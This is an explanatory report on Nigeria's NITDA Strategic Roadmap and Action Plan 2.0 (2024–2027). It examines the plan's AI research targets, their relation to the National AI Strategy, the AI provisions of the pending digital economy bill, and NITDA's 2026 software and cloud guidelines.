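# NITDA's Strategic Roadmap and Action Plan 2.0 (2024–2027) and its treatment of AI

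## What is SRAP 2.0, and how does it differ from the plan before it?

The Strategic Roadmap and Action Plan 2.0 (SRAP 2.0) guides Nigeria's National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA) from 2024 to 2027. It groups the agency's work under eight broad aims, or pillars, which range from digital skills and cybersecurity to the running of the agency itself. No pillar has AI in its name, but the plan includes AI among six technologies in which NITDA wants Nigerian research to rank well, and also covers it under the pillars on law and skills. NITDA offered a draft for download in 2024, but the full text is now hard to find, so this account relies on the agency's statements and press reports.

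The federal government set up NITDA in April 2001, after the cabinet approved a national IT policy. The NITDA Act of 2007 gave the agency its legal basis and requires it to create a framework for planning, researching, standardising and regulating information technology in Nigeria. In practice, NITDA issues standards and guidelines, advises the government, and reviews public bodies' IT projects.

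NITDA is one of seven agencies listed by the Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy ("the ministry"), to which it reports. NITDA's remit is wide, but it excludes telecoms regulation, which is the job of the Nigerian Communications Commission, and personal data, which the Nigeria Data Protection Commission handles. Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi, often called Kashifu Inuwa in the press, has been Director-General during both plans.

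### The first plan, 2021–2024

NITDA launched the first plan, *Strategic Roadmap and Action Plan (SRAP 2021–2024)*, on 29 April 2021 to mark its twentieth anniversary, according to IT Pulse's *Here are the seven pillars of NITDAs 4 year strategic roadmap* (2021). The Nigerian Economic Summit Group, a private-sector think tank, hosts the text. An earlier roadmap ended in 2020, but Abdullahi counts the 2021 plan as the first in the current series.

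President Muhammadu Buhari unveiled a National Digital Economy Policy and Strategy in November 2019, and his minister, Isa Ali Ibrahim Pantami, told every agency under the ministry to write a strategy to match it. NITDA wrote the plan in response. The national policy had eight pillars, and NITDA matched each of its own seven to a different one, leaving out only "solid infrastructure", the fixed and mobile networks that carry broadband.

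Its seven pillars were:

- developmental regulation, meaning rules that open up opportunities in the digital economy;
- digital literacy and skills;
- digital transformation, chiefly of government services;
- digital innovation and entrepreneurship;
- cybersecurity;
- emerging technologies;
- promotion of indigenous content, meaning Nigerian-made hardware, software and services.

Under these headings NITDA set out 63 coded initiatives (Abdullahi has since spoken of 70). Some were concrete, such as plans to train 2,000 artisans to build and repair IT equipment and to help ten states plan their digital transformation. Others were looser, such as regular meetings with the industry. The timetable and performance indicators were in two appendices that are missing from the hosted copy, so it only occasionally shows how NITDA meant to measure success.

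The stated goal of the emerging-technologies pillar was to prepare Nigeria to benefit from new technologies, and the plan's summary refers to their "adoption and adaptation". NITDA listed six initiatives. It would give schools and universities tools and training, run pilot projects with partners, and work with academia on a framework for centres of excellence. It would also test a scheme for members of the National Youth Service Corps (graduates doing a year of service), train young Nigerians more generally, and bring new methods into science and arts teaching. Only the teaching initiative mentions AI, in brackets alongside robotics, quantum computing and the internet of things. Elsewhere in the plan, an internship scheme was to prepare students for work with the National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (NCAIR), NITDA's research centre in Abuja.

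In December 2021, NITDA called stakeholders to Abuja to review and adjust the plan, according to IT Pulse's *NITDA meets stakeholders to review 4 year strategic roadmap and action plan* (2021).

### From draft to working plan

The first plan was based on the policy of Buhari's government. After Bola Ahmed Tinubu became president in 2023, his minister, 'Bosun Tijani, set a new direction in a blueprint published that October, the Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy's *Accelerating our Collective Prosperity through Technical Efficiency* (2023). The blueprint argues that Nigeria will grow faster by using labour and capital more productively than by adding more of either, and that technology is the way to do this. The ministry called it a roadmap, not an operational plan, leaving the detail to agencies such as NITDA.

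NITDA was already discussing the new roadmap publicly by 29 November 2023, when Abdullahi gave a television interview about it. The introduction to CNBC Africa's *Expanding frontiers of Nigeria's tech ecosystem* (2023) lists a "robust technology research ecosystem" and inclusive access to digital infrastructure among the priorities, in nearly the same words as the later pillars.

Abdullahi unveiled the draft at the Omniverse Summit, a conference in Lagos on Africa's digital economy. Digital Times Nigeria reported the event on 1 March 2024. He gave the audience a QR code for downloading the document and asked for comments. NITDA then presented the draft to journalists at a session that Ayshatu S. Rabo described in an undated report for Our Nigeria News. This may have been the same session as the media event in Abuja where Abdullahi presented the plan in mid-May, which allAfrica's *Creates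 6 emerging tech centres* reported.

It is harder to establish when the draft became final. Nairametrics had already dropped the word "draft" in its report of 4 March 2024, so the word's absence is little evidence that the plan was final. NITDA later presented SRAP 2.0 as its working plan at its Co-Create technology expo in Lagos, and BusinessDay reported it that way. Nigeria Communications Week's *NITDA Urges IT Stakeholders to Collaborate with Government to Nurture Start-ups* likewise describes the agency's commitments as "enshrined" in the plan. None of these reports mentions a formal adoption by NITDA's board or the ministry. It is also unclear what the public comments changed, though the names of the pillars stayed almost the same.

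The plan's dates also vary. NITDA's own posts and most press reports give 2024–2027, while THISDAY's *NITDA Partners Lagos Business School on Strategic Roadmap Action Plan* (2026) gives 2023–2027. Abdullahi's remarks at the workshop THISDAY was covering probably explain the difference. He said NITDA wrote the plan in 2023 and asked stakeholders to judge what had happened from that year onwards. The ministry's blueprint also covers 2023–2027, so the two periods are easy to confuse.

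He added that NITDA normally plans three years at a time and needs a new strategy in 2027. A three-year cycle fits a plan running from 2024 to 2027, but not the first plan, which was described as a four-year roadmap and had goals set for the end of 2024. On paper, both plans therefore cover 2024. The starting date also affects NITDA's total results for SRAP 2.0, because work done in late 2023 counts only under the earlier date.

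### The eight pillars

Two accounts of Abdullahi's remarks give the fullest list of SRAP 2.0's pillars. One is a Digital Times Nigeria report from Lagos, and the other is an undated post by Oluwole Alao on NITDA's website, written before June 2024. The table shows each pillar alongside its closest counterpart in the first plan and in the ministry's blueprint, whose five pillars are knowledge; policy; infrastructure; innovation, entrepreneurship and capital; and trade.

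| SRAP 2.0 pillar | What NITDA wants from it | Nearest pillar in the first plan | Nearest pillar in the blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Digital literacy and talent | Nigerians who use IT safely and responsibly, and technical workers trained through the Three Million Technical Talent programme (3MTT) | Digital literacy and skills | Knowledge |
| 2. Technology research | A place in the top quarter worldwide for research in six technologies, including AI | Emerging technologies | Knowledge |
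| 3. Policy implementation and legal framework | Policies and laws that help startups and investors | Developmental regulation | Policy |
| 4. Inclusive access to digital infrastructure and services | Learning centres and innovation hubs, especially in areas without good services | Digital transformation, in part | Infrastructure |
| 5. Cybersecurity and digital trust | Users who have confidence in digital platforms | Cybersecurity | No direct match |
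| 6. Innovation and entrepreneurship | An industry whose members work together, with support for new firms | Digital innovation and entrepreneurship | Innovation, entrepreneurship and capital |
| 7. Partnerships and collaboration | Joint work with outside organisations | No direct match | Trade, in part |
| 8. Organisational culture and workforce | A more agile NITDA | No direct match | No direct match |

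The pillars are matched by subject. In the Lagos report, Abdullahi said only that all the pillars "resonate" with the ministry's five, which is fair for most of them. The link between partnerships and trade is weaker and depends on the ministry's description of its trade pillar as a commitment to global collaboration. The blueprint has no separate pillar for cybersecurity, and the pillar on NITDA's workforce concerns only the agency.

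SRAP 2.0 follows the ministry's plan most closely on knowledge. The ministry grouped talent, research and digital literacy under that heading and set a 2027 target for each. NITDA split the subject into two pillars and kept the ministry's numbers. The ministry also named nine policies and laws for review and implementation, including a National AI Strategy and a digital economy bill, and these fall mostly within NITDA's policy pillar. In one case, it assigned NITDA to help issue a standard for digital public infrastructure (shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange) by the end of 2024.

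The blueprint sits under the priorities of President Tinubu's Renewed Hope Agenda. The Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy listed eight of them in October 2023: food security, ending poverty, economic growth and jobs, access to capital, inclusivity, security, fairness and the rule of law, and fighting corruption. NITDA ties SRAP 2.0 to speeding up economic diversification through industrialisation and digitisation, wording that is not on that list. The Guardian Nigeria's *NITDA advocates ICT investment for inclusive digital access* describes it as coming from Tinubu's "redefined" priorities, so the list had probably changed by the time NITDA was presenting its plan. The link is easy to claim, since almost any technology programme could count as diversification through digitisation.

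### What changed between the plans

SRAP 2.0 keeps much of the previous plan. Both plans devote a pillar to each of skills, regulation, cybersecurity and startups. The goal of 95% digital literacy by 2030, which NITDA took from Buhari's policy in 2021, also remained after the change of government, and Abdullahi still cites it under SRAP 2.0.

The most important change for AI is in the emerging technology pillar. In 2021 NITDA wanted Nigerians to adopt and adapt new technologies, and most of the pillar's initiatives concerned teaching and pilot projects. Condia's *How NITDA can implement its Emerging technologies plan under SRAP* treated adoption as the pillar's objective and examined how the agency would achieve it. SRAP 2.0 replaces that pillar with one for research, which has a world ranking as its target. AI, previously one example in brackets, is now one of six named fields.

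The two plans overlap. The first also provided for research and development, through pilot projects, and had an internal team for research, education and emerging technologies. SRAP 2.0 keeps its idea of university centres of excellence. NITDA still works on adoption, though it no longer has its own pillar. But a research ranking and the spread of a technology are different goals. Nigerian universities could publish far more on AI while farms and ministries used little of it, or the reverse.

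Indigenous content no longer has a named pillar in SRAP 2.0. In the 2021 plan, that pillar had ten coded initiatives, from favouring local firms in government IT projects to setting up an industry for testing Nigerian software. Some of that work may continue under innovation or partnerships, but the public summaries do not show how much.

Digital transformation is also no longer a named pillar. In the first plan, it covered online government services, cloud computing, open data and the digitisation of NITDA itself. The closest pillar in SRAP 2.0, on inclusive access, focuses more on reaching people without good internet connections, although Abdullahi still talks about digitising government processes.

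Partnerships and the agency's own workforce, by contrast, became pillars in SRAP 2.0. In the first plan, they were means of carrying it out. NITDA created a team for funding and partnerships, and planned to train staff and restructure departments. The number of pillars rose from seven to eight, but these two concern how NITDA works more than what it hopes to change in the country.

NITDA's eight pillars for SRAP 2.0 do not include AI, cloud sovereignty (national control over where data sits and who runs the computers) or digital public infrastructure, though some 2026 coverage calls them pillars. The agency's own descriptions may have contributed to the confusion. In ITEdgeNews' *Why digital transformation in Nigeria now depends on trust*, Abdullahi calls the plan a living framework that covers policy, infrastructure, innovation, digital public infrastructure, trade and partnerships. That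 list is closer to the ministry's blueprint than to NITDA's eight pillars. "AI pillar" is best read as a loose name for work that belongs mainly under research, with parts under law and skills.

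## What does the plan set out to do on AI, and how does it connect to the National AI Strategy?

The research pillar of SRAP 2.0 covers six technologies: AI, robotics, drones, the internet of things (devices and sensors that exchange data), blockchain (shared records kept on many computers) and additive manufacturing, or 3D printing. According to Alao, Abdullahi promised to invest deeply in all six. NITDA was already working on the first four through NCAIR.

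### The research pillar

Abdullahi explained the pillar most fully at the May 2024 media event that allAfrica covered. The plan was for NITDA to first find money for research. A special purpose vehicle (a separate legal entity with a single purpose) would then bring together the work on emerging technologies. Universities would host six centres of excellence by 2025, apparently one for each technology. Researchers there would publish in reputable journals, some of their work would reach the market, and Nigeria would rise in the world rankings. Abdullahi said national security, farming, productivity and health care should benefit.

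allAfrica reported several of these steps as complete. According to its report, the government had raised $17.5 million, NITDA had set up the vehicle, researchers had published 40 papers, and 20% of the papers had been commercialised. Only the six centres and the ranking lay in the future.

The figures for papers look more like targets that a reporter mistook for results. Abdullahi had unveiled the draft plan less than three months earlier, and it would be remarkable if eight papers (20 per cent of 40) from a new programme had already led to products. The numbers are also round, as targets tend to be. He did not explain what commercialising a paper means, which could be anything from a licence to a startup.

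A later count supports the same conclusion, though it has its own problems. NCAIR's *NAIS @ 2 Years Impact Story* (2026), a compilation of AI activity since work on the national strategy began, reports that Nigeria went from zero to 20 peer-reviewed AI papers in the 18 months to August 2025. On that count there were no AI papers in early 2024, so 40 by May would be very hard to explain unless nearly all of them concerned the other five technologies. But zero cannot be right for the whole country, because the same compilation lists a best-paper award that Data Science Nigeria won at a 2024 workshop and more than 28 acceptances at leading AI conferences. NCAIR must have been counting a narrower set of papers that it does not define.

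The $17.5 million is harder to judge. It could also be a target, or money that funders had pledged but not paid. It is more than twice the size of the research fund the ministry announced 18 months later, yet allAfrica doesn't name a funder, the special purpose vehicle or the vehicle's owner. Without those details, nobody outside NITDA can trace the money.

### What "top 25" would mean

allAfrica quoted Abdullahi as saying the pillar's ranking target was "among the top 25 percent of nations globally". Other press reports change this to very different targets, either the top 25 countries or the "25 percentile".

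In a ranking of 190 countries, being in the top 25 countries means placing 25th or better, while being in the top 25 percent means placing 47th or better, since a quarter of 190 is 47.5. The 25th percentile, read literally, is the point that a quarter of countries fall below, which is roughly 143rd place.

Nigeria ranked 72nd in the 2025 Government AI Readiness Index from the consultancy Oxford Insights, its most recent position in a relevant ranking. NCAIR notes that this was up from 103rd in 2023 and placed Nigeria fourth in sub-Saharan Africa. Nigeria would have to climb 25 more places to reach the top quarter, and 47 to reach the top 25 countries. If "percentile" is taken literally, Nigeria had met the target before the plan began, with 40 places to spare. NITDA can hardly have meant that, so "percentile" is probably a slip for "percent".

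None of these reports names the ranking that NITDA would use, and the choice matters. The Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy's draft *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) cites several. It describes the Oxford Insights index as a measure of how effectively countries adopt AI for the public good, which is different from research. It also puts Nigeria 61st of 62 countries in the Global AI Index, which covers investment, innovation and implementation. A top-quarter place there would be 15th or better. A third ranking, by researchers at Tufts University, covers only 25 countries, so Nigeria is in the top 25 even though it ranks last.

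None of these indices covers drones, blockchain or 3D printing, so even a very good AI result would show only that part of the aim had been met. The 31-place rise is weak evidence of progress on the research pillar, because NCAIR itself links it to governance, policy direction and institutional capacity and does not mention research output. Low research spending also makes the aim look harder to reach. In the draft strategy, the ministry cited World Bank figures that put Nigeria's spending on research and development at about 0.2% of GDP, against a world average of 2.2%.

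### The National AI Strategy

The ministry began work on the strategy promised in its blueprint with a workshop of about 120 Nigerian experts from 15 to 18 April 2024. It had a draft by August, and consultation continued until January 2025. Ozibo (2025), in *Nigeria launches National AI Strategy to drive AI development and productivity*, reported a launch in Lagos in April 2025, but the ministry did not publish the document until 19 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy released National Artificial Intelligence*. The delay shifted the period the strategy covers from 2024–2028 in the draft to 2025–2029 in the published version.

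The three goals stayed the same: economic growth and competitiveness, social development and inclusion, and technological advancement and leadership. So did the five pillars.

The first pillar is infrastructure. The ministry wants national centres for high-performance computing, clusters of AI computers that run mainly on clean energy, and tax breaks for companies that invest in either. The second is an AI "ecosystem" of partnerships, startup accelerators, centres of excellence and incentives for foreign experts to work in Nigeria. The third, adoption, includes plans for using AI in particular industries, better public data, training, and a national fund for AI research and development. The fourth, responsible AI, provides for an expert group on ethics and a way of assessing projects before anyone deploys them. The fifth, governance, covers national principles, a regulator and a framework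 for managing risk.

Buza and Taha (2026), in *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach*, count 34 implementation strategies in the published National AI Strategy and describe it as non-binding. The August 2024 draft had 32, so the list seems to have changed little before publication. The entry *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026) in the OECD's database of AI policies highlights two of the strategy's few numerical targets: AI skills for at least 70% of Nigerians aged 16 to 35 in the workforce, and a cut of five percentage points in unemployment.

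It is unclear when the strategy took effect. In March 2026, TechEconomy's *Nigeria AI strategy* described it as ready for rollout but awaiting final approval from the National Assembly. Yet ITEdgeNews' *GISTNigeria accelerates digital economy push with e-governance bill and AI implementation drive* reported that Abdullahi, speaking for the minister at a workshop in Abuja, said Nigeria had moved from writing policy to carrying it out. A non-binding strategy does not normally need a parliamentary vote, so TechEconomy may have been referring to the digital economy bill.

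### Which came first

NITDA probably did not write SRAP 2.0 to carry out the National AI Strategy, since the draft plan came first. Abdullahi had unveiled it by 1 March 2024, six weeks before the ministry's workshop and about a year and a half before the strategy came out.

In the August 2024 draft of the strategy, the ministry reverses the relationship, listing both of NITDA's plans under "NAIS in Context with Other Strategies" as existing policies on which it built the strategy. It credits SRAP 2.0 with making AI a focus technology and with recognising the need for centres of excellence and closer work between universities and industry. It also credits the first plan with establishing NCAIR, which cannot be right, because Buza and Taha date the centre to November 2020, five months before NITDA launched that plan.

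Both documents come from the ministry's blueprint, which is enough to explain their overlap. NITDA can use its SRAP programmes to deliver parts of the strategy, and by 2026 it was presenting its work that way, but it did not choose the plan's AI commitments to meet the strategy's. Its first chance to choose commitments for that purpose will be the plan that follows in 2027, when the strategy will still have two years left.

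The table sets the AI commitments side by side, taking the strategy's from the August 2024 draft.

| Subject | SRAP 2.0 | National AI Strategy | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centres of excellence | Six in universities by 2025, for six technologies | AI centres for particular sectors, with no number or date | Close |
| Research money | A reported $17.5 million for six technologies | A national AI research and development fund, with no amount | Close |
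| Bringing research to market | 20% of papers | A partnership of researchers, entrepreneurs and investors | Same aim, different method |
| World standing | Top quarter in six technologies | "Global leader" in responsible AI, with no rank | Loose |
| Computing power | No AI commitment in the public accounts | National computing centres and clean-energy clusters | New in the strategy |
| Use of AI by industry | No pillar of its own | Plans for each sector and showcase projects | New in the strategy |
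| Ethics and risk | General work on policy and law | An ethics group, project assessments, a regulator and a risk framework | New in the strategy |

On research, NITDA gave a number of centres and a date, while the ministry gave neither. Most of the ministry's additions, such as large computing centres or a new regulator, are things an IT agency could not deliver alone.

### Who leads

The ministry leads the strategy, and the OECD entry describes NITDA as "a key implementing body", but the draft does not assign any of the initiatives under its five pillars to an agency. Its chapter on implementation consists only of headings for governance, milestones, monitoring and funding. As of April 2026, the OECD entry recorded a mechanism for monitoring the strategy and an evaluation still to come.

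NCAIR has a somewhat clearer role. Buza and Taha call it the government's designated body for AI research, capacity building and governance, and NCAIR's own compilation describes it as the strategy's anchor within the public sector. It shares coordination with the Nigeria AI Collective, a network funded by the philanthropic organisation Luminate. In February 2025 the government also created a National AI Trust of ten AI experts and two ministers. Its mandate includes raising money and overseeing AI development, according to the OECD database's entry *National Artificial Intelligence Trust* (2025), so NITDA does not have final authority over either.

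NITDA and the ministry share more people than their organisation charts show. The Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy's published *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) lists about 150 contributors, only three of them under NITDA's name. But its closing page credits the strategy's "modelling" to Olubunmi Ajala as national director of NCAIR, and NCAIR's compilation describes him as the minister's technical adviser, so work by one body can easily end up in the other's list of achievements.

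### Do the six centres exist?

There is no public sign that NITDA opened its six university centres by the end of 2025. This is weak evidence that it did not, since the agency may have set up something without publicising it, but a centre of excellence has to be known to do its job. Three other public schemes also involve universities and the number six, which makes the question confusing.

One belongs to the Tertiary Education Trust Fund (TETFund), a federal body that finances public universities and colleges. In March 2026 it announced plans for centres of excellence in robotics, coding, AI, machine learning and cybersecurity at six institutions. These would bring its total from 30 to 36, according to *TETFund to establish AI, robotics, cybersecurity centres in 6 Nigerian universities* (Onah, 2026). TETFund was still inaugurating the committee that would look for suitable hosts.

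Another is a network of University Innovation Pods, or UniPods, which help researchers turn their work into products. The government runs it with TETFund and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), using more than ₦30 billion of public money across Nigeria's six geopolitical zones. UNDP's *Nigeria activates Mining Technology UniPod* reports that the first to open was an AI pod at the University of Lagos, in April 2026. That pod is the closest match to the university AI centre Abdullahi described, but it opened after his deadline and under a different programme.

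The third scheme is the ministry's ₦12 billion (about $8 million) research fund, which Tijani announced in November 2025 at a NITDA conference in Abuja. Olomu (2025), in *Nigeria targets academia as a catalyst for R&D in tech*, reported that each research hub would involve six universities. NCAIR describes six clusters with up to 36 professors and more than 200 researchers, which would match one professor per university. An even split would give each cluster ₦2 billion. The money comes under Project BRIDGE, the government's programme to extend the fibre network (Technology Times, *Project BRIDGE*).

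ITPulse lists the themes of these clusters as connectivity, digital public infrastructure, digital skills, job creation, trust and safety, and AI. The clusters do not fulfil NITDA's promise, because they cover only AI among SRAP 2.0's six technologies and leave out the others, such as robotics and drones. In April 2026 NCAIR was still writing about the researchers in the future tense, so the fund had probably produced little research by then.

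### What NITDA and NCAIR have built

NCAIR's best-known product is N-ATLAS, an open-source language model for Nigerian languages. NCAIR calls it the first multilingual model in Africa with government backing, and lists it among six language models from Nigeria, labelling only N-ATLAS as national. The model is a joint achievement, since the ministry launched it, the technology company Awarri helped to develop it, and NCAIR distributes it. It fits the strategy's goal of local AI expertise better than it fits the research pillar's measures, which cover journal papers and centres.

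The Nigeria Artificial Intelligence Research Scheme fits the pillar more closely. It has given grants to 45 researchers and startups through a website on NITDA's domain, though the ministry counts the grants as its own in the draft strategy. These grants are the clearest case of public money reaching AI researchers. They date from August 2024 or earlier, so they fall in the plan's first months at the latest.

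NITDA also launched an accelerator with Meta for startups that build AI tools for farming, health care and security. Each startup gets six weeks of technical training, six months of further support and up to $25,000, without giving up shares. NCAIR hosted the website of a livestock hackathon that had 497 applications and ten finalist teams. These efforts fit the innovation pillar better than the research pillar.

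NCAIR's compilation also lists other activity, but Tijani writes in the foreword that the strategy did not cause everything on the list. Its largest figure is $1.85 billion in AI investment, of which more than $1.6 billion is for data centres. The data centres it describes belong to companies such as Equinix, Kasi Cloud and the telecoms operator MTN. They add to the computing capacity that the strategy calls for, but they are not the national centres in its first pillar.

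### AI inside the agency

NITDA's most specific plans for AI concern its own operations. On 11 March 2025 it released an 18-month plan for using AI internally, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Transformation Roadmap*. Buza and Taha give two targets, which are to halve document processing time and to have 80% of staff using AI tools.

The roadmap describes four systems. One reads incoming documents and sends them to the right desk, and another tracks tasks, deadlines and compliance. A third looks for emerging issues and helps staff draft regulations. The last stores the agency's knowledge and helps staff find it and write new documents. These systems fit better under SRAP 2.0's eighth pillar, on NITDA's workforce, than under research.

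By May 2026 NITDA had AI systems routing documents and tracking work, Digital Times Nigeria reported, which corresponds to the first two systems. Aristotle Onumo, a NITDA director, was speaking for Abdullahi at a civil service conference. The plan had also grown from 18 months to three years, according to ITEdgeNews' *NITDA DG urges responsible AI adoption, human accountability*, which should let new staff pick up the work of those who leave. The original 18 months ran out in September 2026. If the three years also count from March 2025, NITDA has until March 2028, after SRAP 2.0 ends. Having the systems in use does not show that documents move twice as fast or that four in five staff use the tools.

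## How does the plan approach digital regulation, and what rules on AI have followed?

The third pillar of SRAP 2.0 covers policy implementation and the legal framework. According to Nairametrics' *NITDA unveils SRAP to push Nigeria's digital literacy to 70% by 2027* (2024), Abdullahi said NITDA would strengthen both, with everyone in the industry contributing to national goals. He did not list any laws, set a deadline or announce a rule on AI. Since the National AI Strategy is non-binding, any binding rules on AI have to come from the digital economy bill or NITDA's own guidelines.

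### What NITDA can do without an Act

NITDA issues guidelines, such as the *Guideline for Licensing IT Projects Clearance Compliance Assurance Firms* (2026), under section 6 of its 2007 Act. The agency drafts each guideline and the Director-General signs it, without a vote in the National Assembly.

NITDA treats at least some of its guidelines as law. Under its *National Software Testing Guideline* (2026), any breach counts as a violation of the 2007 Act. NITDA has more control over government than over companies, because public bodies need its approval (IT project clearance) for their technology projects. A company that never sells to government faces no such requirement.

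But a guideline can only use powers that the Act already gives NITDA. NITDA would need a new Act to fine an AI company a share of its revenue or order it to compensate people it has harmed.

### The AI chapter of the bill

The National Assembly's *National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, 2025* (2025) has 84 sections, mostly on electronic contracts, digital signatures and online government services. Sections 63 to 79 deal with AI and other new technologies. Senators have since amended the bill, so the current version may differ from the 2025 text described below.

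The bill makes NITDA the regulator of "artificial intelligence agents", meaning anyone who develops, deploys, operates or supplies an AI system, not software that acts on its own. This includes public bodies and foreign companies whose systems people use in Nigeria. The bill's definition of AI includes statistical and optimisation methods, so the law could cover a bank's credit-scoring model as well as a chatbot.

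Section 63 sets out seven principles for AI systems. They must be fair, transparent and explainable, safe, and subject to meaningful human oversight. A specific person or organisation must be accountable for each system, people must be able to contest its decisions and obtain redress, and it must comply with existing law. NITDA could change or add to these principles by regulation, which is an unusually wide power for an agency to have over the text of an Act.

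Section 64 turns the principles into duties. Developers and operators would have to manage risks, assess impacts, guard against discrimination, keep auditable records and tell users what a system can and cannot do. How demanding these duties are depends on the system's risk, its stage of development and the organisation's technical and economic capacity. There is no separate list of duties for high-risk systems, and the closest provision is a requirement to allow human intervention where a system may pose significant risks to people's rights.

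The bill does not set risk classes either. Under section 65, NITDA may create them by regulation, with the minister's approval, after weighing eight factors, including the severity of possible harm, whether the effects are reversible, and how autonomously the system acts. Until NITDA creates them, a company would have to judge for itself how much the law requires of it.

NITDA would accredit independent auditors and carry out its own inspections, and it could require audits and impact assessments. It could also suspend activities involving an AI system that poses imminent or serious risks. The minister would publish an annual report on compliance and the effects of AI in different sectors, based on NITDA's recommendation.

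If NITDA finds a violation after an investigation, it can order the offender to fix the problem, compensate victims or account for the profits. It can also impose a penalty of up to ₦10 million or 2% of the previous year's gross revenue from Nigeria, whichever is higher. The 2% limit applies once that revenue exceeds ₦500 million, so a company earning ₦50 billion in Nigeria could pay up to ₦1 billion. A startup earning ₦20 million could pay up to ₦10 million, half its revenue. A foreign company with many Nigerian users but almost no Nigerian revenue could also be fined at most ₦10 million, or about $6,700 at the late-2025 exchange rate. Courts could award damages in addition to the penalty.

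Eight sections cover sandboxes and testbeds, in which NITDA would relax some rules while a company tries out a product under supervision. Priorities would include Nigerian startups, locally developed technology and products for underserved groups. Participants would still have to meet basic obligations on safety, data protection, consumer rights and national security, and report regularly on incidents and complaints. When the trial ended, they would have to comply in full, apply for authorisation or stop. NITDA could count good results as evidence of compliance.

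Section 78 leaves other emerging technologies to a framework that the federal government would write later. The bill defines these technologies to include blockchain, 3D printing and robotics, three more of the six technologies in SRAP 2.0.

### Press descriptions of the bill

IT Edge News.Africa's *NITDA's Q2 2026 Momentum* (2026), a favourable profile of the agency, describes a stricter law than the 2025 text.

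| Press description | 2025 text |
|---|---|
| AI systems in high-risk sectors need registration and a licence | No general duty to register or obtain a licence; licences come up only as a possible next step after a sandbox |
| Independent audits every year | NITDA may require audits, with no fixed interval; the annual duty is the minister's report |
| NITDA can block platforms | NITDA can suspend dangerous AI activities, but the AI chapter has no power to block platforms |
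| Penalties of up to ₦10 million or 2% of annual turnover | The higher of the two, counting only revenue from Nigeria |
| Explainable AI for systems that affect rights or finances | Explainability for every AI system |

NITDA could introduce some of the missing rules later, since section 67 lets it make regulations for the safe, ethical and lawful use of AI. The profile may describe how the agency intends to use that power, or it may describe a later draft.

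### Where the bill stands

Senator Shuaib Salisu, who chairs the Senate's committee on ICT and cybersecurity, gave the last clear account of the bill's progress. In ThisDay's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026), published on 9 July, he said the bill had passed its first and second readings, was at third reading and would become law within weeks. A third reading is a chamber's final vote on a bill. Both chambers must agree on the text before it goes to the president for assent.

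No report of the bill's passage or assent appears to have been published by early December 2026, so it is safest to treat the bill as pending. Salisu's committee held a public hearing on 23 July, but allAfrica's *Senate Pushes to Compel Social Media Giants to Open Nigeria Offices* (2026) describes the hearing as covering other bills, including one for a National AI Academy in Ekiti State. The Open Government Partnership's *Advance Inclusive and Responsible Digital Governance*, a set of commitments led by NITDA, lists a "National Digital Economy and E-Governance Act, 2024" among existing frameworks, though no such Act was in force.

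The bill's content is also uncertain. Salisu said it runs to 78 pages and puts AI systems into "about four or five" categories with different requirements for deployment. The 2025 text has 58 numbered pages and no such categories. Senators may have added risk categories in 2026, but the only reason Salisu gave for that year's changes was to match the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime.

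### The software standards of 2026

While the bill was pending, NITDA used its existing powers. On 14 July 2026 Abdullahi signed three guidelines on how to develop software, how to test it and who may test it. Together they form the National Software Quality Assurance Framework.

NITDA's *National Software Development Guideline* (2026) covers AI because it defines software to include AI systems and "algorithmic decision-making" tools. Developers using AI must add safeguards, transparency measures and governance controls "appropriate to their use". NITDA does not specify what these are, so developers have little guidance on how to comply.

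The testing guideline is potentially the stronger rule. Nobody may put software into operation until an independent organisation licensed by NITDA has tested and certified it, except in an emergency, when testing must follow within 30 days. But the guideline lists AI testing only as a possible extra requirement, and gives no method for checking a model for bias, false statements or unsafe behaviour. Owners must also renew a certificate after any change that materially affects the software's risk. Retraining a model could well be such a change, but NITDA has not said so.

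NITDA's *Software Testing Organisations Licensing Guideline* (2026) bases how thoroughly software must be tested on its risk class. Software is scored from 1 to 5 on each of five measures: possible harm, regulatory requirements, technical complexity, data sensitivity and performance. A total of 18 or more, or a score of 5 on any measure, puts it in Class A, the highest risk. Class B covers totals of 11 to 17 with no score of 5, and Class C covers totals of 10 or less with no score above 3. Some systems are automatically in Class A, including medical devices, autonomous vehicles and services for more than five million citizens.

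Some AI tools could fall between these classes. For example, a small lender's credit-scoring tool might score 4 for handling personal financial data, 3 for falling under data protection law and the minimum of 1 on everything else. Its total of 10 would be too low for Class B, but the 4 would rule out Class C. NITDA can reclassify software after an assessment, so it could settle such cases individually. The scoring also does not measure how independently a system acts or whether it might discriminate, so it is a poor substitute for the AI risk classes that the bill would allow.

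None of the three guidelines took effect when Abdullahi signed them, because each lets NITDA set the starting date. Riliwan (2026), in *NITDA sets Q2 2027 deadline for mandatory government software testing*, reported that enforcement would begin in the second quarter of 2027. The rules formally cover all software in Nigeria, including small businesses' websites, but they will bind government first because certification will become a condition of IT project clearance. For private software, NITDA has a broad prohibition but has set no specific fine for breaking it, and few months remain in the plan's term for enforcement.

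### The cloud documents

NITDA's cloud rules concern the computers that AI runs on. In October 2025 it issued the *National Cloud Policy 2025* (2025), which it labelled mandatory. On 4 August 2026 it signed a cloud computing guideline, a technical guideline and an assurance framework for digital infrastructure, according to Shuaib S. Agaka's *Nigeria's Sovereign Cloud Moment* (allAfrica, 2026). It also presented an investment strategy, which is meant to attract investors and sets no rules. NITDA plans to certify cloud companies, data centres and suppliers of computing power for AI under these documents.

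Two weeks later the federal government released a National Digital Cloud Policy. According to the law firm Templars' *Nigeria's National Digital Cloud Policy* (2026), it replaces a 2019 cloud policy and took effect immediately, except for the part on sovereign data, which needs the president's approval. Federal bodies must choose cloud services first for new systems and buy them through Galaxy Backbone, the government's IT infrastructure company. States may opt in. Providers must register before selling through the government's new marketplace. Companies can still send ordinary commercial data abroad.

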